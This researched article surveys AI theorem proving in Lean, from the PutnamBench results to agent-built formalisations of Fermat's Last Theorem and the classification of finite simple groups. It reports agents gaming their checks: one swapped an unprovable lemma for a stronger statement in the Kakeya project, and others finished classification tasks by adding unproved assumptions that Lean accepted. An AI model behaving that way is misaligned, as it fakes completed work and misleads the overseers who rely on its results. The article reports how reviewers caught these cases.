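The benchmark miniF2F contains formal versions of high-school competition problems, from the American AMC contests to the IMO. In 2021, when it was released, no prover could solve more than 29.2% of its test problems, according to *SqueezeBench* (Manrique, Xia and Szeider, 2026). Seed-Prover reached 99.6% in July 2025, missing one problem. Some of the problems that were hardest for it, such as AMC questions that involve counting the roots of a polynomial, are fairly easy in prose but hard in Lean because the details are awkward to handle there. A miniF2F score therefore partly measures skill with Lean and Mathlib.

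PutnamBench is harder. Its 672 problems come from the Putnam competition, where the median score is typically zero out of 120. In July 2024, George Tsoukalas, one of the benchmark's developers, reported on the Lean forum that existing methods had solved only one of the 640 problems it then contained. The next rows of the table come from a January 2026 leaderboard in *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (2026), and the last comes from Logical Intelligence's *Aleph prover* (2026).

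| System | Problems solved | Computing per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Any method tested by July 2024 | 1 of 640 | – |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | 47 of 672 | 1,024 attempts |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 | 86 of 672 | 184 attempts |
| Seed-Prover | 329 of 672 | Medium setting |
| Seed-Prover 1.5 | 581 of 672 | 10 days on an Nvidia H20 chip |
| Aleph Prover, January 2026 | 668 of 672 | $68 on average |
| Aleph Prover, August 2026 | 672 of 672 | $74 on average |

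The systems used very different amounts of computing, so the table does not compare them on equal terms. Raising the spending limit alone made a large difference. In the January results, Aleph Prover solved 500 problems with a limit of $100 per problem, 637 with a limit of $400 and 668 with a limit of $1,400. Its complete run in August cost just under $50,000 and averaged about six hours per problem. Manrique and colleagues note that perfect scores had been reported for four systems by October 2026.

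While working on PutnamBench, Aleph Prover found 28 problems, about 4% of the benchmark, whose Lean statements did not match the original English. It proposed corrections, people at Logical Intelligence checked each one, and the official benchmark now includes all 28. The errors had remained even though PutnamBench's developers had cross-checked their translations and AI researchers had been testing provers on them for two years. AI can evidently help find mistakes in formal statements, but Aleph Prover had the English problem to compare each one with.

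According to Axiom's *From Seeing Why to Checking Everything* (2026), its system AxiomProver solved all twelve problems from the December 2025 Putnam competition in Lean, eight of them within the exam time. The company says it received the problems from a proctor as each part of the exam began, so the system could not have memorised the answers.

SqueezeBench, a new benchmark from Manrique and colleagues, instead uses problems without a known general answer. One asks for the shortest ruler with n marks in which no two pairs of marks are the same distance apart. For four marks the answer is 6, with marks at 0, 1, 4 and 6. For 28 marks, the bounds proved in the benchmark place it between 536 and 585. A system has to propose a better bound and prove it in Lean, and the next system has to beat that bound. Agents running Anthropic's Opus 5 improved all 20 initial bounds with at most an hour on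 each, but never improved on the best published results. Agents running newer models then improved 19 of those 20 bounds further. Unlike PutnamBench, SqueezeBench requires the system to choose what to prove, although people still define the problems.

Competition problems are self-contained, but *Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025) points out that important research usually combines ideas from many papers. A system doing research mathematics therefore also has to find the right papers, reason from them and formalise their contents. In the most prominent attempt at research mathematics in 2025, mathematicians did much of this preparation for the AI.

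### Gauss and the strong prime number theorem

The prime number theorem states that the number of primes up to x is approximately x/log x, with a relative error that tends to zero as x grows. The strong form also limits how large the error can be. In a standard formulation,

$$\psi(x)=x+O\!\left(x\,e^{-c\sqrt{\log x}}\right)$$

Here ψ(x) is the sum of log p over all prime powers pᵏ up to x, and c is a positive constant. The error divided by x shrinks faster than any fixed power of 1/log x.

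Kontorovich and Terence Tao were leading a volunteer project to formalise several versions of the theorem in Lean. Software engineers with a few free hours at weekends proved some of the lemmas, Kontorovich told the Simons Foundation, and workshop participants later spent five eight-hour days on the remaining goals for one proof. In February 2025, the proof of the strong form still needed the Borel–Carathéodory theorem, a result in complex analysis. Kontorovich called it "a rate-limiting step" in a forum exchange with Shuhao Song, who had formalised the strong form in another proof assistant, Isabelle.

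Large projects like this one rely on a blueprint, a document in ordinary mathematical prose that divides a proof into definitions and lemmas, links each to its Lean version and shows the dependencies among them. A volunteer or an AI agent can prove one lemma without mastering the whole argument.

The start-up Math Inc. gave a blueprint to its agent, Gauss. The resulting formalization, published in September 2025, took three weeks and has about 25,000 lines of Lean and 1,100 theorems and definitions, according to Math Inc.'s *The strong Prime Number Theorem*. Gauss generated four of the main files, covering complex analysis and the Riemann zeta function. The team adapted three others from the volunteer project by changing some statements and having Gauss repair the proofs.

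Poiroux (2025) answered questions about the method for the company on the Lean forum, in the thread *Math, Inc, and Gauss discussion*. Gauss worked mainly upwards from the lemmas that depended on no others, translating each blueprint entry into Lean and trying to prove it. When it failed, it reported whether it had mistranslated the statement, the step was too large, or the blueprint was wrong. People then rewrote the entry or added intermediate steps. One lemma about an antiderivative ended up with a network of supporting lemmas. Gauss improved during the project, and later entries left it larger gaps to fill.

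The team checked critical Lean statements by hand for mistranslations. In an example from Rute, the blueprint needs the fact that one half is less than one, and the agent writes `1/2 < 1`. Lean treats these as whole numbers by default and rounds 1/2 down to 0. The agent can prove the statement, but it is no use in an argument about real numbers. Poiroux confirmed that mistranslations had occurred a few times. Gauss sometimes skipped the faulty lemmas later and sometimes used them.

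A faulty lemma in the middle of the project could waste time, but it could not make Lean accept a false final theorem. Only an error in the final theorem's statement, or in a definition it relies on, could have led to the wrong result.

### How much people contributed

Mathematicians on the forum disputed how much of the achievement was Gauss's. Adam Topaz found the result impressive, but he thought most of the blueprint's lemmas were steps an ordinary proof would leave unstated, and that calling the blueprint "high level" was "pretty generous". Poiroux agreed that it was denser than the blueprints of other projects. He said people had written it, although a language model had generated some of the informal proofs. Kontorovich similarly said that the mathematician Jared Lichtman broke the argument down, and Gauss did the translation and the proofs.

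Math Inc. contrasted Gauss's three weeks with about 18 months for the volunteer project. Rute considered this unfair because many of the volunteers were learning Lean as they went. Song and Bowen Yao's Isabelle proof is a better comparison. Kontorovich reported in a talk that, by their account, it took them a month. They could, however, draw on a much larger library of complex analysis. Gauss was fast, but not much faster than two experts with a better library. The three weeks also do not show how long Gauss would have needed without the human blueprint.

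The quality of the code was another concern. Filippo Nuccio searched it for `structure` and `class`, the Lean keywords for organising related concepts, and found neither. Rute counted about 30 definitions, all basic. David Renshaw found a duplicate lemma and others that followed immediately from results already in Mathlib. Kim Morrison reported that one file failed with a newer version of the libraries, and argued that an agent must be able to fix such failures if others are to build on its work. These problems make the code less useful as a foundation for more mathematics, though they do not affect the validity of the theorem.

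Christian Szegedy, who led the Gauss team, was less worried about errors in formal statements. He told Kontorovich that mathematics corrects itself, because people find the error in a useful statement when they try to build on it, and an error in a useless statement does no harm. Kontorovich gives a supporting example. Someone wants to state that for every positive ε there is a natural number N with 1/N < ε, but forgets to require that N is positive. Mathlib defines 1/0 as 0, so taking N = 0 proves the statement. The mistake becomes apparent when someone tries to use the result to prove that 1/n tends to 0.

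Kontorovich nevertheless holds himself responsible for every formal statement, whether a person or an AI translated it. His caution makes more sense for safety specifications than for mathematics. Engineers may use a specification only to approve one system, so the first sign of a mistake could be an accident, whereas mathematicians may use a lemma hundreds of times and have more chances to notice an error.

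Gauss soon needed less guidance. By March 2026 it had formalised the solution to the sphere-packing problem in 24 dimensions in two weeks, starting from the original paper alone, according to Math Inc. (2026). On other projects, people still had to catch errors in formal statements. *Numina Fuse* (Asher, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a formalisation of the three-dimensional Kakeya conjecture, a problem in geometry, in which agents and people shared a blueprint. One agent could not prove a lemma, so it replaced the statement with a stronger one that was impossible to prove. A mathematician noticed the change during review. People later found three similar errors, including an assumption that nothing could satisfy.

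The team responded by having AI reviewers look for counterexamples and impossible assumptions and compare each Lean statement with its blueprint entry. By the end of the project, unmonitored groups of agents worked more effectively than agents under step-by-step human guidance. One researcher directing two Claude models formalised the rest of the proof in two weeks.

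## Fermat's Last Theorem formalised in eleven days

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any n greater than 2. Pierre de Fermat wrote it in the margin of a book around 1637, and Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. In August 2026, dozens of AI agents running on an internal version of Claude, Anthropic's language model, formalised a proof in Lean in eleven days. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), this is the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem.

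Mathematicians had expected the work to take years. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London has a five-year, £1 million grant to formalise a more modern proof. He had promised his funder only to reduce the theorem to results known by the 1980s, as he explains in *FLT* (2026) on his blog, Xena.

### The proof the agents followed

The agents did not have to discover a proof. They followed a 1995 exposition of Wiles's argument by Henri Darmon, Fred Diamond and Richard Taylor. In outline, it works by contradiction:

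1. Suppose that aᵖ + bᵖ = cᵖ for some prime p. These numbers define an elliptic curve, y² = x(x − aᵖ)(x + bᵖ), which mathematicians call the Frey curve.
2. Wiles's argument shows that the curve is modular. This means that counting its points in arithmetic modulo each prime gives numbers that match the coefficients of a modular form, a highly symmetric function.
3. A theorem of Kenneth Ribet then produces a modular form of an especially simple kind.
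4. No modular form of that kind exists, so the original solution cannot exist either.

The second and third steps need further deep theorems, including one by Barry Mazur and another by Robert Langlands and Jerrold Tunnell. Mathlib lacked much of the necessary mathematics, and Buzzard estimates that the literature runs to thousands of pages. He notes that this argument covers only prime exponents of 17 and above. An earlier Lean project, flt-regular, had already proved the theorem for smaller primes.

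### Why the first attempts failed

Claude's first attempts at the formalisation failed. The agents had some early success but quickly lost track of the project's state and stopped collaborating effectively. They also duplicated one another's work, according to DAPLab, a research lab at Columbia University. These attempts still supplied about 7% of the final proof's lines, excluding generated boilerplate.

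One way to divide up a large proof is to write an outline with `sorry` placeholders and ask agents to fill them in. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Prove2Me*, give two reasons why this fails with many agents. When one agent changes a lemma, Lean has to recompile every file that depends on it, and agents that edit the same files interfere with one another. Earlier projects used ordinary version control, in which a maintainer or coordinating agent merges each change into a shared copy, but the merge queue became the bottleneck.

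### How Prove2Me divides the work

The formalisation succeeded after the team moved to Prove2Me, an open platform that Anthropic researcher Tianyi Peng had designed with collaborators at Columbia.

Prove2Me stores the statement of each theorem apart from its proof. The statement goes on a "card", together with the definitions it needs and a description in ordinary language. Once an agent has published a card, nobody can change it. The proof goes in another file, and it may use the statements on other cards, even if nobody has proved them yet. Here is a small example, using the definition of odd numbers from the first section:

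```lean
-- A card that nobody has proved yet
theorem odd_mul (a b : Nat) (ha : odd a) (hb : odd b) :
    odd (a * b) := by sorry

-- A proof for another card, which uses the first
theorem solution (n : Nat) (h : odd n) : odd (n * n * n) :=
  odd_mul (n * n) n (odd_mul n n h h) h
```

The first card states that the product of two odd numbers is odd. The second file uses this twice to prove that the cube of an odd number is odd. Lean can check the second file immediately, and Prove2Me records that the theorem about cubes depends on the one about products. When an agent proves the first card, the platform marks both theorems as proved. Agents can keep splitting a hard theorem this way until the pieces are small enough to prove.

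The links between cards form a dependency graph. An agent can query the platform for unproved statements that are ready to be proved, so it does not have to track the state of the whole project. It can then prove one statement without compiling the theorems that depend on it.

The ordinary-language descriptions make the cards searchable. Prove2Me tells agents to search for an existing theorem before adding a new one, and it credits contributors when other proofs use their statements. Agents still duplicated work inside the proofs, where they wrote helper lemmas that had no cards. By Claude's own count, roughly two in five theorem statements in the proof files also appear word for word in another proof file. One basic lemma appears in more than 300 files.

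Storing statements and proofs separately also produced an unusually large number of files. Sebastian Ullrich (2026), one of Lean's developers, counted 60,475 of them, compared with 8,312 in Mathlib. The median file has 63 lines, while Mathlib's has 186.

The platform's contribution to the success is unclear. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* calls Prove2Me the only variable that changed between failure and success, but Anthropic reports no controlled comparison. In one of Chen, Lu and colleagues' case studies, six agents on two consumer subscriptions formalised a textbook in 13 days, producing 151,000 lines. An earlier project used 30,000 agents and about $100,000 of computing to produce 130,000 lines from a different textbook. The later project had both a new platform and stronger models, and the researchers say they cannot separate the two effects.

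### Agents reviewing statements

In an ordinary Prove2Me project, people review the goal, the definitions and the main intermediate results before the agents begin. In the Fermat project, the agents wrote every statement except the goal. Other agents usually checked that a statement was true before work on its proof began.

The cards are checked first because Lean will accept a proof that relies on a false one. Suppose the card above had left out the condition that b is odd. An agent could still have used it to prove the theorem about cubes, but nobody could have proved the card itself, because 1 × 2 is even. Every proof that relied on it would have stayed unfinished until someone noticed the mistake.

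Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* gives a timeline of the project with excerpts from the agents' reasoning. Some of the checks were simple arithmetic. One statement listed the rational points on the curve y² + y = x³ + x² − 9x − 15. The reviewing agent substituted x = 5 and y = 9 and got 90 on both sides. It relied on its memory of a published result to confirm that the list was complete.

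About an hour and a half before the project finished, one agent objected to a lemma that another had approved. The lemma concerned maps between abelian varieties, which are shapes whose points can be added together, like those of an elliptic curve. The approving agent had assumed that if two maps f and g agree after their outputs are multiplied by a number r, then f and g must be the same.

A clock shows why this can fail. Let f leave every time unchanged, and let g add six hours. The two maps are different, but doubling the result of either gives the same time, because the extra six hours become twelve. The cancellation would have been valid if the lemma had required the maps to respect addition on the varieties. The reviewer rechecked its argument, found the mistake and decided to post a correction.

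That morning, a reviewer had approved another false lemma after arguing that a particular case worked. A second agent computed the case and found a counterexample before anyone had started on a proof.

Claude chose most of these excerpts, and Anthropic did not independently verify the mathematics in them. They show how the reviews worked, but not what proportion of false statements the reviewers missed. As with Gauss, a missed error could waste the agents' time but could not make Lean accept a false final theorem.

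### Size, cost and human contributions

The agents started on 7 August and proved the last open statement at 10 p.m. Eastern Time on 17 August. They had proved about 2,100 theorems by the second day and more than 10,000 by the sixth. They often greatly overestimated how long the work would take. On the morning of the fifth day, for example, their shared plan allowed one to three weeks for the rest of Mazur's theorem, but they finished it that evening.

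The final proof uses 29,511 theorems, with about 533,000 helper lemmas inside their proofs. It has about 13 million lines of Lean, or about 10.5 million without generated boilerplate, making it more than five times the size of Mathlib. The line count overstates how much mathematics it contains, because about a fifth of the lines in the proof files are exact copies of declarations elsewhere in the project.

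The agents produced about six billion output tokens. The Next Web estimates that these would have cost $300,000 at the public price of Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic describes as roughly comparable to the internal model. The estimate excludes the cost of the text the agents read and of the computers that ran Lean.

During the project, people wrote no mathematics or Lean except the one-line statement of the goal. They occasionally offered encouragement or commented on priorities. Peng, for example, said "Jacobian as a scheme sounds high priority" and asked for Mazur's theorem to be finished soon.

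The agents also relied on a lot of earlier human work. Besides the published proof, they had Mathlib, Buzzard's unfinished project and flt-regular. They adapted 106 files from the last two, and their opening reduction followed the published blueprint from Buzzard's project. They worked more independently than Gauss, the agent that formalised the strong prime number theorem in 2025, because nobody rewrote steps for them when they got stuck. But they were still translating a known argument, guided by experts' accounts of its main steps.

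Anthropic later repeated the formalisation without Prove2Me and without a researcher directing the work. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes the experiment, which used an early version of that newer model. One lead agent assigned work to 999 helpers. They shared files through the version-control system Git and used a database to claim tasks and exchange notes.

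| | August 2026 | Repeat, published in November |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | Dozens | 1,000 |
| Time | 11 days | 28.7 hours |
| Output tokens | About 6 billion | About 2 billion |
| Lines of Lean | About 13 million | About 1.9 million |
| Coordination | Prove2Me | Git and a shared database |

The repeat had a substantial head start because Anthropic gave the agents 60 statements to prove (the final theorem and 59 milestones), the necessary definitions, and 47 lemmas already proved in August. Much of the work of deciding how to divide the proof was therefore already done. The experiment still suggests that stronger models can coordinate through general-purpose tools if each agent has its own computing resources. When Anthropic put 100 agents on one machine, it had to stop or restart more than half of the runs because memory, disk space or processing power ran out.

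### How people and independent software checked the proof

When Prove2Me marked Fermat's Last Theorem as proved, nobody had yet checked the proof as a whole. The platform checks each card separately, assuming the statements that its proof uses. If two theorems relied on each other, both files could pass this check even though neither had been proved. One Claude agent advised colleagues that night to describe the theorem as "proved on prove2me, pending the independent re-check".

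The next morning, the team recompiled all 29,511 theorems outside the platform. The planned re-check included confirming that each proof matched its card and that the dependencies were not circular. A day later, the team built everything as a single Lean project, set to fail if the final theorem depended on `sorry` or on any axiom beyond Lean's three standard ones. The build also derived Mathlib's statement of Fermat's Last Theorem from the agents' version.

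Anthropic then ran two outside tools on the files. Comparator, a tool from Lean's developers that compares a submission with a trusted statement, confirmed that the agents had proved the intended theorem and replayed the entire proof through Lean's kernel. Nanoda, an independent kernel written in Rust, accepted every declaration. Anthropic had to modify nanoda slightly to make it fast enough, but did not change its logical rules.

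A second kernel helps because Lean can have bugs. Five days after Anthropic's announcement, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) described a bug that made Lean display a very short, bogus proof of the theorem as checked.

Buzzard also checked the result himself. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), he recalls that he put the code in a sandbox in case it was harmful, and ran out of memory when he tried to compile it. He told Anthropic that he could make no claims about the proof until he had seen it compile. The company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 GB of memory, and he compiled the code on that. Compiling the proof took nearly 20 times as long as compiling Mathlib. He also ran Comparator.

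Buzzard also looked for signs of cheating, according to The Next Web. He asked an AI agent to find every line that was neither a definition nor a proof, since such lines might change how Lean behaves. The agent found about 100, and Buzzard saw that they only defined a convenient tactic. He concluded that the agents were extremely unlikely to have cheated, because the code plainly developed the mathematics that the proof needs.

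### Buzzard's assessment

Buzzard wrote that, mathematically, the formalisation "tells us essentially nothing". He was already 99.9% sure that the published proof was correct, and he said most number theorists were completely sure. As far as he could tell, the agents had faithfully followed the early literature and added nothing to it.

He was much more enthusiastic about what the project showed about autoformalisation. He expects that if agents can formalise thousands of pages in eleven days, they will start formalising new research as it appears. This would expose papers that rely on results "known to the experts" but never properly written down. He is particularly interested in the Langlands program, a large area of modern number theory whose literature he does not fully trust.

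Buzzard also told Anthropic that AI-written formalisations are now "robust enough to be built upon". The Fermat proof partly supports this, because the agents built many layers of theorems on their own earlier work. But the proof is less robust when Lean and Mathlib change. Moving the project from Lean 4.30 to 4.33 and the matching version of Mathlib changed about 26% of its theorem proofs, and 19% needed individual repairs. Mathematicians had criticised the same weakness, on a much smaller scale, in Gauss's code a year earlier.

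The code is also unsuitable for Mathlib. Anthropic published it without comments, and more than 900 files exceed the library's length limit. Many of the code's main results cover only the special cases that the Fermat proof needs, whereas Mathlib's maintainers want general theorems. Human reviewers are scarce too. The Next Web reports that Mathlib has around 3,000 open proposals for changes and does not accept reviews by AI.

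Buzzard still has work to do because his grant also commits him to adding basic objects of modern number theory to Mathlib and creating a document through which people can explore the modern proof. He doubts that Anthropic will create such a document.

### A goal that fits on one line

People could trust the result without reading 13 million lines because the goal is so short. Apart from its labels and the order of its conditions, the Lean statement is:

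```lean
theorem fermat (a b c n : ℕ) (h₁ : 0 < a) (h₂ : 0 < b)
    (h₃ : 0 < c) (h₄ : 3 ≤ n) : a ^ n + b ^ n ≠ c ^ n
```

The symbol ℕ stands for the natural numbers, which include zero in Lean. The first three conditions make a, b and c positive, and the fourth makes n at least 3. The conclusion is that aⁿ + bⁿ does not equal cⁿ.

Even a statement this short can be wrong. Buzzard gives a version that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem but leaves out the three conditions requiring the numbers to be positive. It is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the agents could never have proved it. A more dangerous mistake would have made the theorem too easy, such as requiring n to be a multiple of 4, a case that Fermat himself could prove. A reader who knows the original theorem would spot the extra condition immediately.

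The statement also uses only whole numbers, addition, powers and comparisons, which Lean users rely on constantly. Elliptic curves and modular forms appear only in the proof, so the theorem's meaning does not depend on the agents' versions of those concepts, which do not always match the published ones. Asher (2026), in *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*, used AI agents to compare parts of the code with the literature. For example, the standard definition of a modular curve involves a geometric map, while the Lean definition requires only that certain coefficients match. Asher did not find a Lean proof connecting the two. None of the differences he investigated revealed an error in the mathematics.

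Because of such differences, nobody should cite the intermediate theorems as formal versions of the published ones. The differences cannot change the meaning of the final theorem, because its statement mentions none of these concepts. People therefore had to check only one line, and the agents could safely write the other 29,510 statements.

Few formalisation goals are as easy to state as Fermat's Last Theorem. Some theorems need thousands of lines of definitions before anyone can state them, and an error in those definitions changes what the theorem means. The same is true of a safety certificate for an AI system, because its statement includes the world model and the safety specification.

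## The classification of finite simple groups and the Stacks Project

In October 2026, Axiom Math completed the first computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which many mathematicians consider the longest proof ever written. Nine days after announcing the proof, the company released a Lean version of the Stacks Project, a reference work of about 7,500 pages on algebraic geometry. Both projects produced more code than the formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem, and both depend much more on their definitions than it does. The classification takes thousands of lines to state, and the Stacks Project exists so that others can use its definitions and results.

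### What the classification states

A group is a collection of transformations that one can combine and undo. A cube, for example, has 24 rotations that leave it looking the same. Doing one after another gives another of the 24, and each has an inverse. Finite groups break down into simple groups, which do not break down any further, much as whole numbers break down into primes. The classification, as Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) summarises it, states that every finite simple group is one of the following:

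- a cyclic group of prime order, such as the five rotations of a regular pentagon
- an alternating group, which consists of the permutations of at least five objects that an even number of swaps can produce
- a member of one of 16 infinite families "of Lie type", constructed over finite number systems
- one of 26 "sporadic" groups that fit no family, the largest of which, the Monster, has about 8 × 10⁵³ elements.

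Finding these groups was difficult, but much of the work was proving that there are no others. Testa (2026), in *CFSG*, outlines the strategy, which starts by assuming that some finite simple groups are missing from the list and taking the smallest. All the simple groups inside its subgroups must then be on the list. In 1963, Walter Feit and John Thompson proved that such a group has an even number of elements. It therefore contains an involution, an element that gives the identity when applied twice. Mathematicians then study the elements that commute with the involution and try to use them to show that the whole group was on the list after all.

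The full proof of the classification takes up roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. It is hard to check partly because of its length and partly because, as Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *FormaTheoria*, the papers often leave their dependencies unstated and use different definitions and conventions. Daniel Gorenstein announced in 1983 that the classification was complete, but one case, the "quasithin" groups, still had a gap. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith closed it in 2004 with a proof of 1,221 pages. Other mathematicians later found another omitted case and repaired the proof.

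### Twenty-four days in October

Axiom's staff first divided the proof into a blueprint of 108 milestones and about 380 tasks, according to *数十agent，24天挑战数学界巨型工程，还揪出40年前漏洞* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. The first AI agents started on 2 October. Dozens of them claimed tasks on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and passed unproved prerequisites to one another, as the agents in the Fermat project had done. Some agents split up theorems or searched for existing results, while others wrote proofs, reviewed statements or merged code. Mathematicians stepped in at the main obstacles, and engineers kept the system running.

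Early on, agents often completed a task by adding an assumption that nobody had proved. This small illustration uses the odd numbers from earlier sections:

```lean
-- The task: prove that the cube of an odd number is odd
theorem cube (n : Nat) (h : odd n) : odd (n * n * n)

-- A submission that adds an assumption called "key"
theorem cube (n : Nat) (h : odd n)
    (key : ∀ a b : Nat, odd a → odd b → odd (a * b)) :
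    odd (n * n * n) := key (n * n) n (key n n h h) h
```

Lean accepts the second theorem, which contains no `sorry`. But it proves only that the cube is odd if products of odd numbers are odd, and that assumption was the part that needed proof. Axiom had to delete tens of thousands of lines that depended on such assumptions.

The agents also wrote code faster than Lean could check it, so engineers built a shared store of results that Lean had already checked. By 10 October the agents had proved that the Monster exists and is simple. Three days later, dozens of agents wrote code all day but completed only one milestone, because the remaining tasks contained many hidden smaller problems and the agents could not tell how much was left. Axiom divided these tasks further and required the agents to explain how the smaller results would combine into the result Axiom needed.

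Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that the finished project has 43.1 million lines of Lean and 2.05 million declarations, and draws on 715 papers and books. That is nearly 3,000 lines of Lean for each page of the original proof. About 1.2 million of the lines came from an earlier project at Tsinghua University. Axiom reports that the final theorem uses only Lean's standard axioms. The repository lists the project's review status as self-assessed, so outside mathematicians have yet to confirm that its definitions match the published ones.

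### Errors in the published proof

The agents recorded hundreds of problems in the literature, according to 虎嗅网's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026). Most were typos, mistakes in tables or missing conditions. Axiom lists 34 as noteworthy deviations from the published record.

Mathematicians expected to find some errors. Capdeboscq, Gorenstein and colleagues have spent decades writing a more unified version of the proof. They keep a public list of corrections to their volumes and thank 18 people for finding the errors. Formalisation also exposes slips that a human reader would silently correct.

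One of the 34 was in Aschbacher and Smith's work on quasithin groups. A lemma stated that two quantities were equal, and the agents found a group for which one was 1 and the other should have been 2. Replacing the equation with an inequality made the lemma true. But a later argument had used the equation, so the team also had to extend an earlier part of the proof to cover the affected cases.

The most serious problem concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, which Cook (2026), in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem*, explains using two definitions. For a group G, O(G) is the largest normal subgroup with an odd number of elements. (A normal subgroup is one that mathematicians can factor out when they break a group into simpler ones.) For an involution t, the centraliser C_G(t) is the set of elements that commute with t. The group is unbalanced if, for some involution t,

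$$O(C_G(t)) \not\subseteq O(G)$$

One example is the group G of even permutations of the numbers 1 to 7. G is simple, so O(G) contains only the identity. Let t swap 1 with 2 and 3 with 4. The two 3-cycles on 5, 6 and 7 commute with t, and together with the identity they make up O(C_G(t)). This subgroup has three elements, so it is not contained in O(G).

The theorem limits what an unbalanced group can look like. *Finite Groups with Small Unbalancing 2-Components* (Gilman and Solomon, 1979) stated a version of it as a conjecture, in which such a group must contain a component of one of a few kinds. These include alternating groups on an odd number of objects, as in the example. This lets mathematicians infer the structure of an unknown group from a small part of it.

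Axiom chose to follow a proof that John Walter published in 1986. At one step, Walter assumes that if a group belongs to a certain family, so do the simple groups inside the centraliser of an involution. The agents found a counterexample, PSL₂(49), a group of two-by-two matrices over a number system with 49 elements. Raising every matrix entry to the seventh power is a symmetry of this group, and doing it twice changes nothing. The symmetry leaves unchanged the matrices whose entries come from the smaller system with seven elements, and these give the group PSL₂(7), which Walter's family excludes.

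The theorem was still true, but Axiom needed another proof. Switching to the newer version of the classification would have meant formalising many more results. Axiom instead consulted Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon, who had both worked on the classification, and a theory that Solomon published in 1976 suggested another route. The agents then completed the proof by proving a new result, "Preservation of simple tops", which shows that a simple group found inside one subgroup persists in certain related subgroups. After the project ended, Axiom's mathematicians found a shorter argument that does not need the new result.

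The agents found a 40-year-old mistake and proved a new theorem to get around it. Specialists guided the repair, but few specialists know this literature well enough to help.

### FormaTheoria's slower start

FormaTheoria, the Tsinghua project whose code Axiom reused, is a system built by Nie, Zhang and colleagues. Between 22 January and 2 August 2026 it formalised four major theorems from the classification, starting with Feit and Thompson's, in about 994,000 lines. The researchers gave it three sources, and it found another twelve as it worked. When a proof relied on a result missing from the library, the system located the source, formalised the result and returned to the proof. The longest chain of dependencies had 458 steps.

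Yuan Zhou, one of the researchers, said in early September that a complete formalisation was still a very long way off (韩, 2026, *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程*). Axiom finished one less than two months later. Axiom's 24 days and FormaTheoria's seven months don't allow a fair comparison of the two systems, because Axiom started with Tsinghua's code and had people prepare a blueprint.

FormaTheoria gives better evidence than Axiom's project about how often AI mistranslates mathematics, because its developers recorded the results of their reviews. After Lean had accepted each statement, AI reviewers compared it with the original text. In one book, they sent back 11 of the 14 sections at the first review. In a separate test on ten definitions and theorems, the system translated six correctly without review, nine when a reviewer explained the mistakes, and all ten with improved review criteria as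 well. Ten items are too few to establish an error rate, but the test shows that another AI could catch many of the errors at this stage if it had the source text.

The code is also long. A team of 15 took six years and about 150,000 lines, including supporting libraries, to formalise Feit and Thompson's theorem in Rocq. Nie and colleagues acknowledge that building a library quickly does not by itself make it concise or reusable.

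### The 5,600 lines behind the statement

Feit and Thompson's theorem is easy to state in Lean. The separate project *odd-order*, which proved it in July 2026, needs one line to say that every finite group with an odd number of elements is "solvable", and Mathlib already defines each term. The classification also looks short. van Doorn (2019), in *Formal Abstract of the CFSG*, stated it in an older version of Lean, without a proof, roughly like this:

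```lean
theorem classification (G : Group)
    (h1 : is_finite G) (h2 : is_simple G) :
    is_cyclic_of_prime_order G ∨ is_alternating G ∨
    is_of_lie_type G ∨ is_sporadic G
```

The symbol ∨ means "or". Most of the content is in the definitions of the last two terms, which have to specify 16 infinite families and 26 individual groups.

Axiom's version takes these definitions from Tau Ceti, an AI-generated library. The file containing the statement imports more than 250,000 lines. Kevin Buzzard, who had checked the Fermat proof, estimates on Xena that about 5,600 of those lines are crucial to the statement's meaning. He has not met anyone who claims to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups. He considers the fact that Axiom's code proves the statement by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right.

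This is a good argument for this particular theorem, although it may sound circular. Suppose an agent had defined the Monster incorrectly, so that some other group took its place on the list. The real Monster would then be a finite simple group that was not on the list, so the statement would be false, and nobody could prove it unless Lean itself had a bug. An error in any other sporadic group, or a family with a missing member, would have the same effect.

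The proof is much weaker evidence that the list contains nothing extra. The theorem would still be true if the list included an additional group, and it would be trivial if a family were defined so loosely that every simple group belonged to it. Such a loose definition is unlikely here, because the agents had to work through the difficult mathematics in the literature and got stuck where the literature was wrong. The list could still contain smaller mistakes of this kind.

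Further proofs could rule out many of these mistakes without anyone reading all 5,600 lines. For instance, Axiom's agents proved that their Monster is simple. *A constructive ATLAS of finite simple groups in Lean* (Höhn, 2026) constructs 15 of the sporadic groups and eight of the infinite families, and proves each group's size and simplicity. If someone proved that Axiom's versions have the same structure as Höhn's, a mistake would have to appear in both to go unnoticed.

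Buzzard's argument would be much less reassuring for a safety specification that lists forbidden outcomes, because leaving a hazard off the list makes the proof easier, not impossible.

### Definitions for other people to use

The Stacks Project began in 2005, when the mathematician Johan de Jong set out to write an introduction to algebraic stacks, a kind of geometric space. Hundreds of people have since contributed to it. Every result has a proof and a permanent four-character tag, and each proof cites the tags of the results it uses. Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* presents a translation of the whole work into about 16 million lines of Lean. The translation keeps the same tags so that readers can compare each Lean statement with the original.

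When a project has one final theorem, people can ignore most of the definitions that appear only in its proof, such as the Fermat project's non-standard modular curves. A library has no final theorem, so none of its definitions can be ignored in this way. Other people will import them and rely on them to mean what their names suggest.

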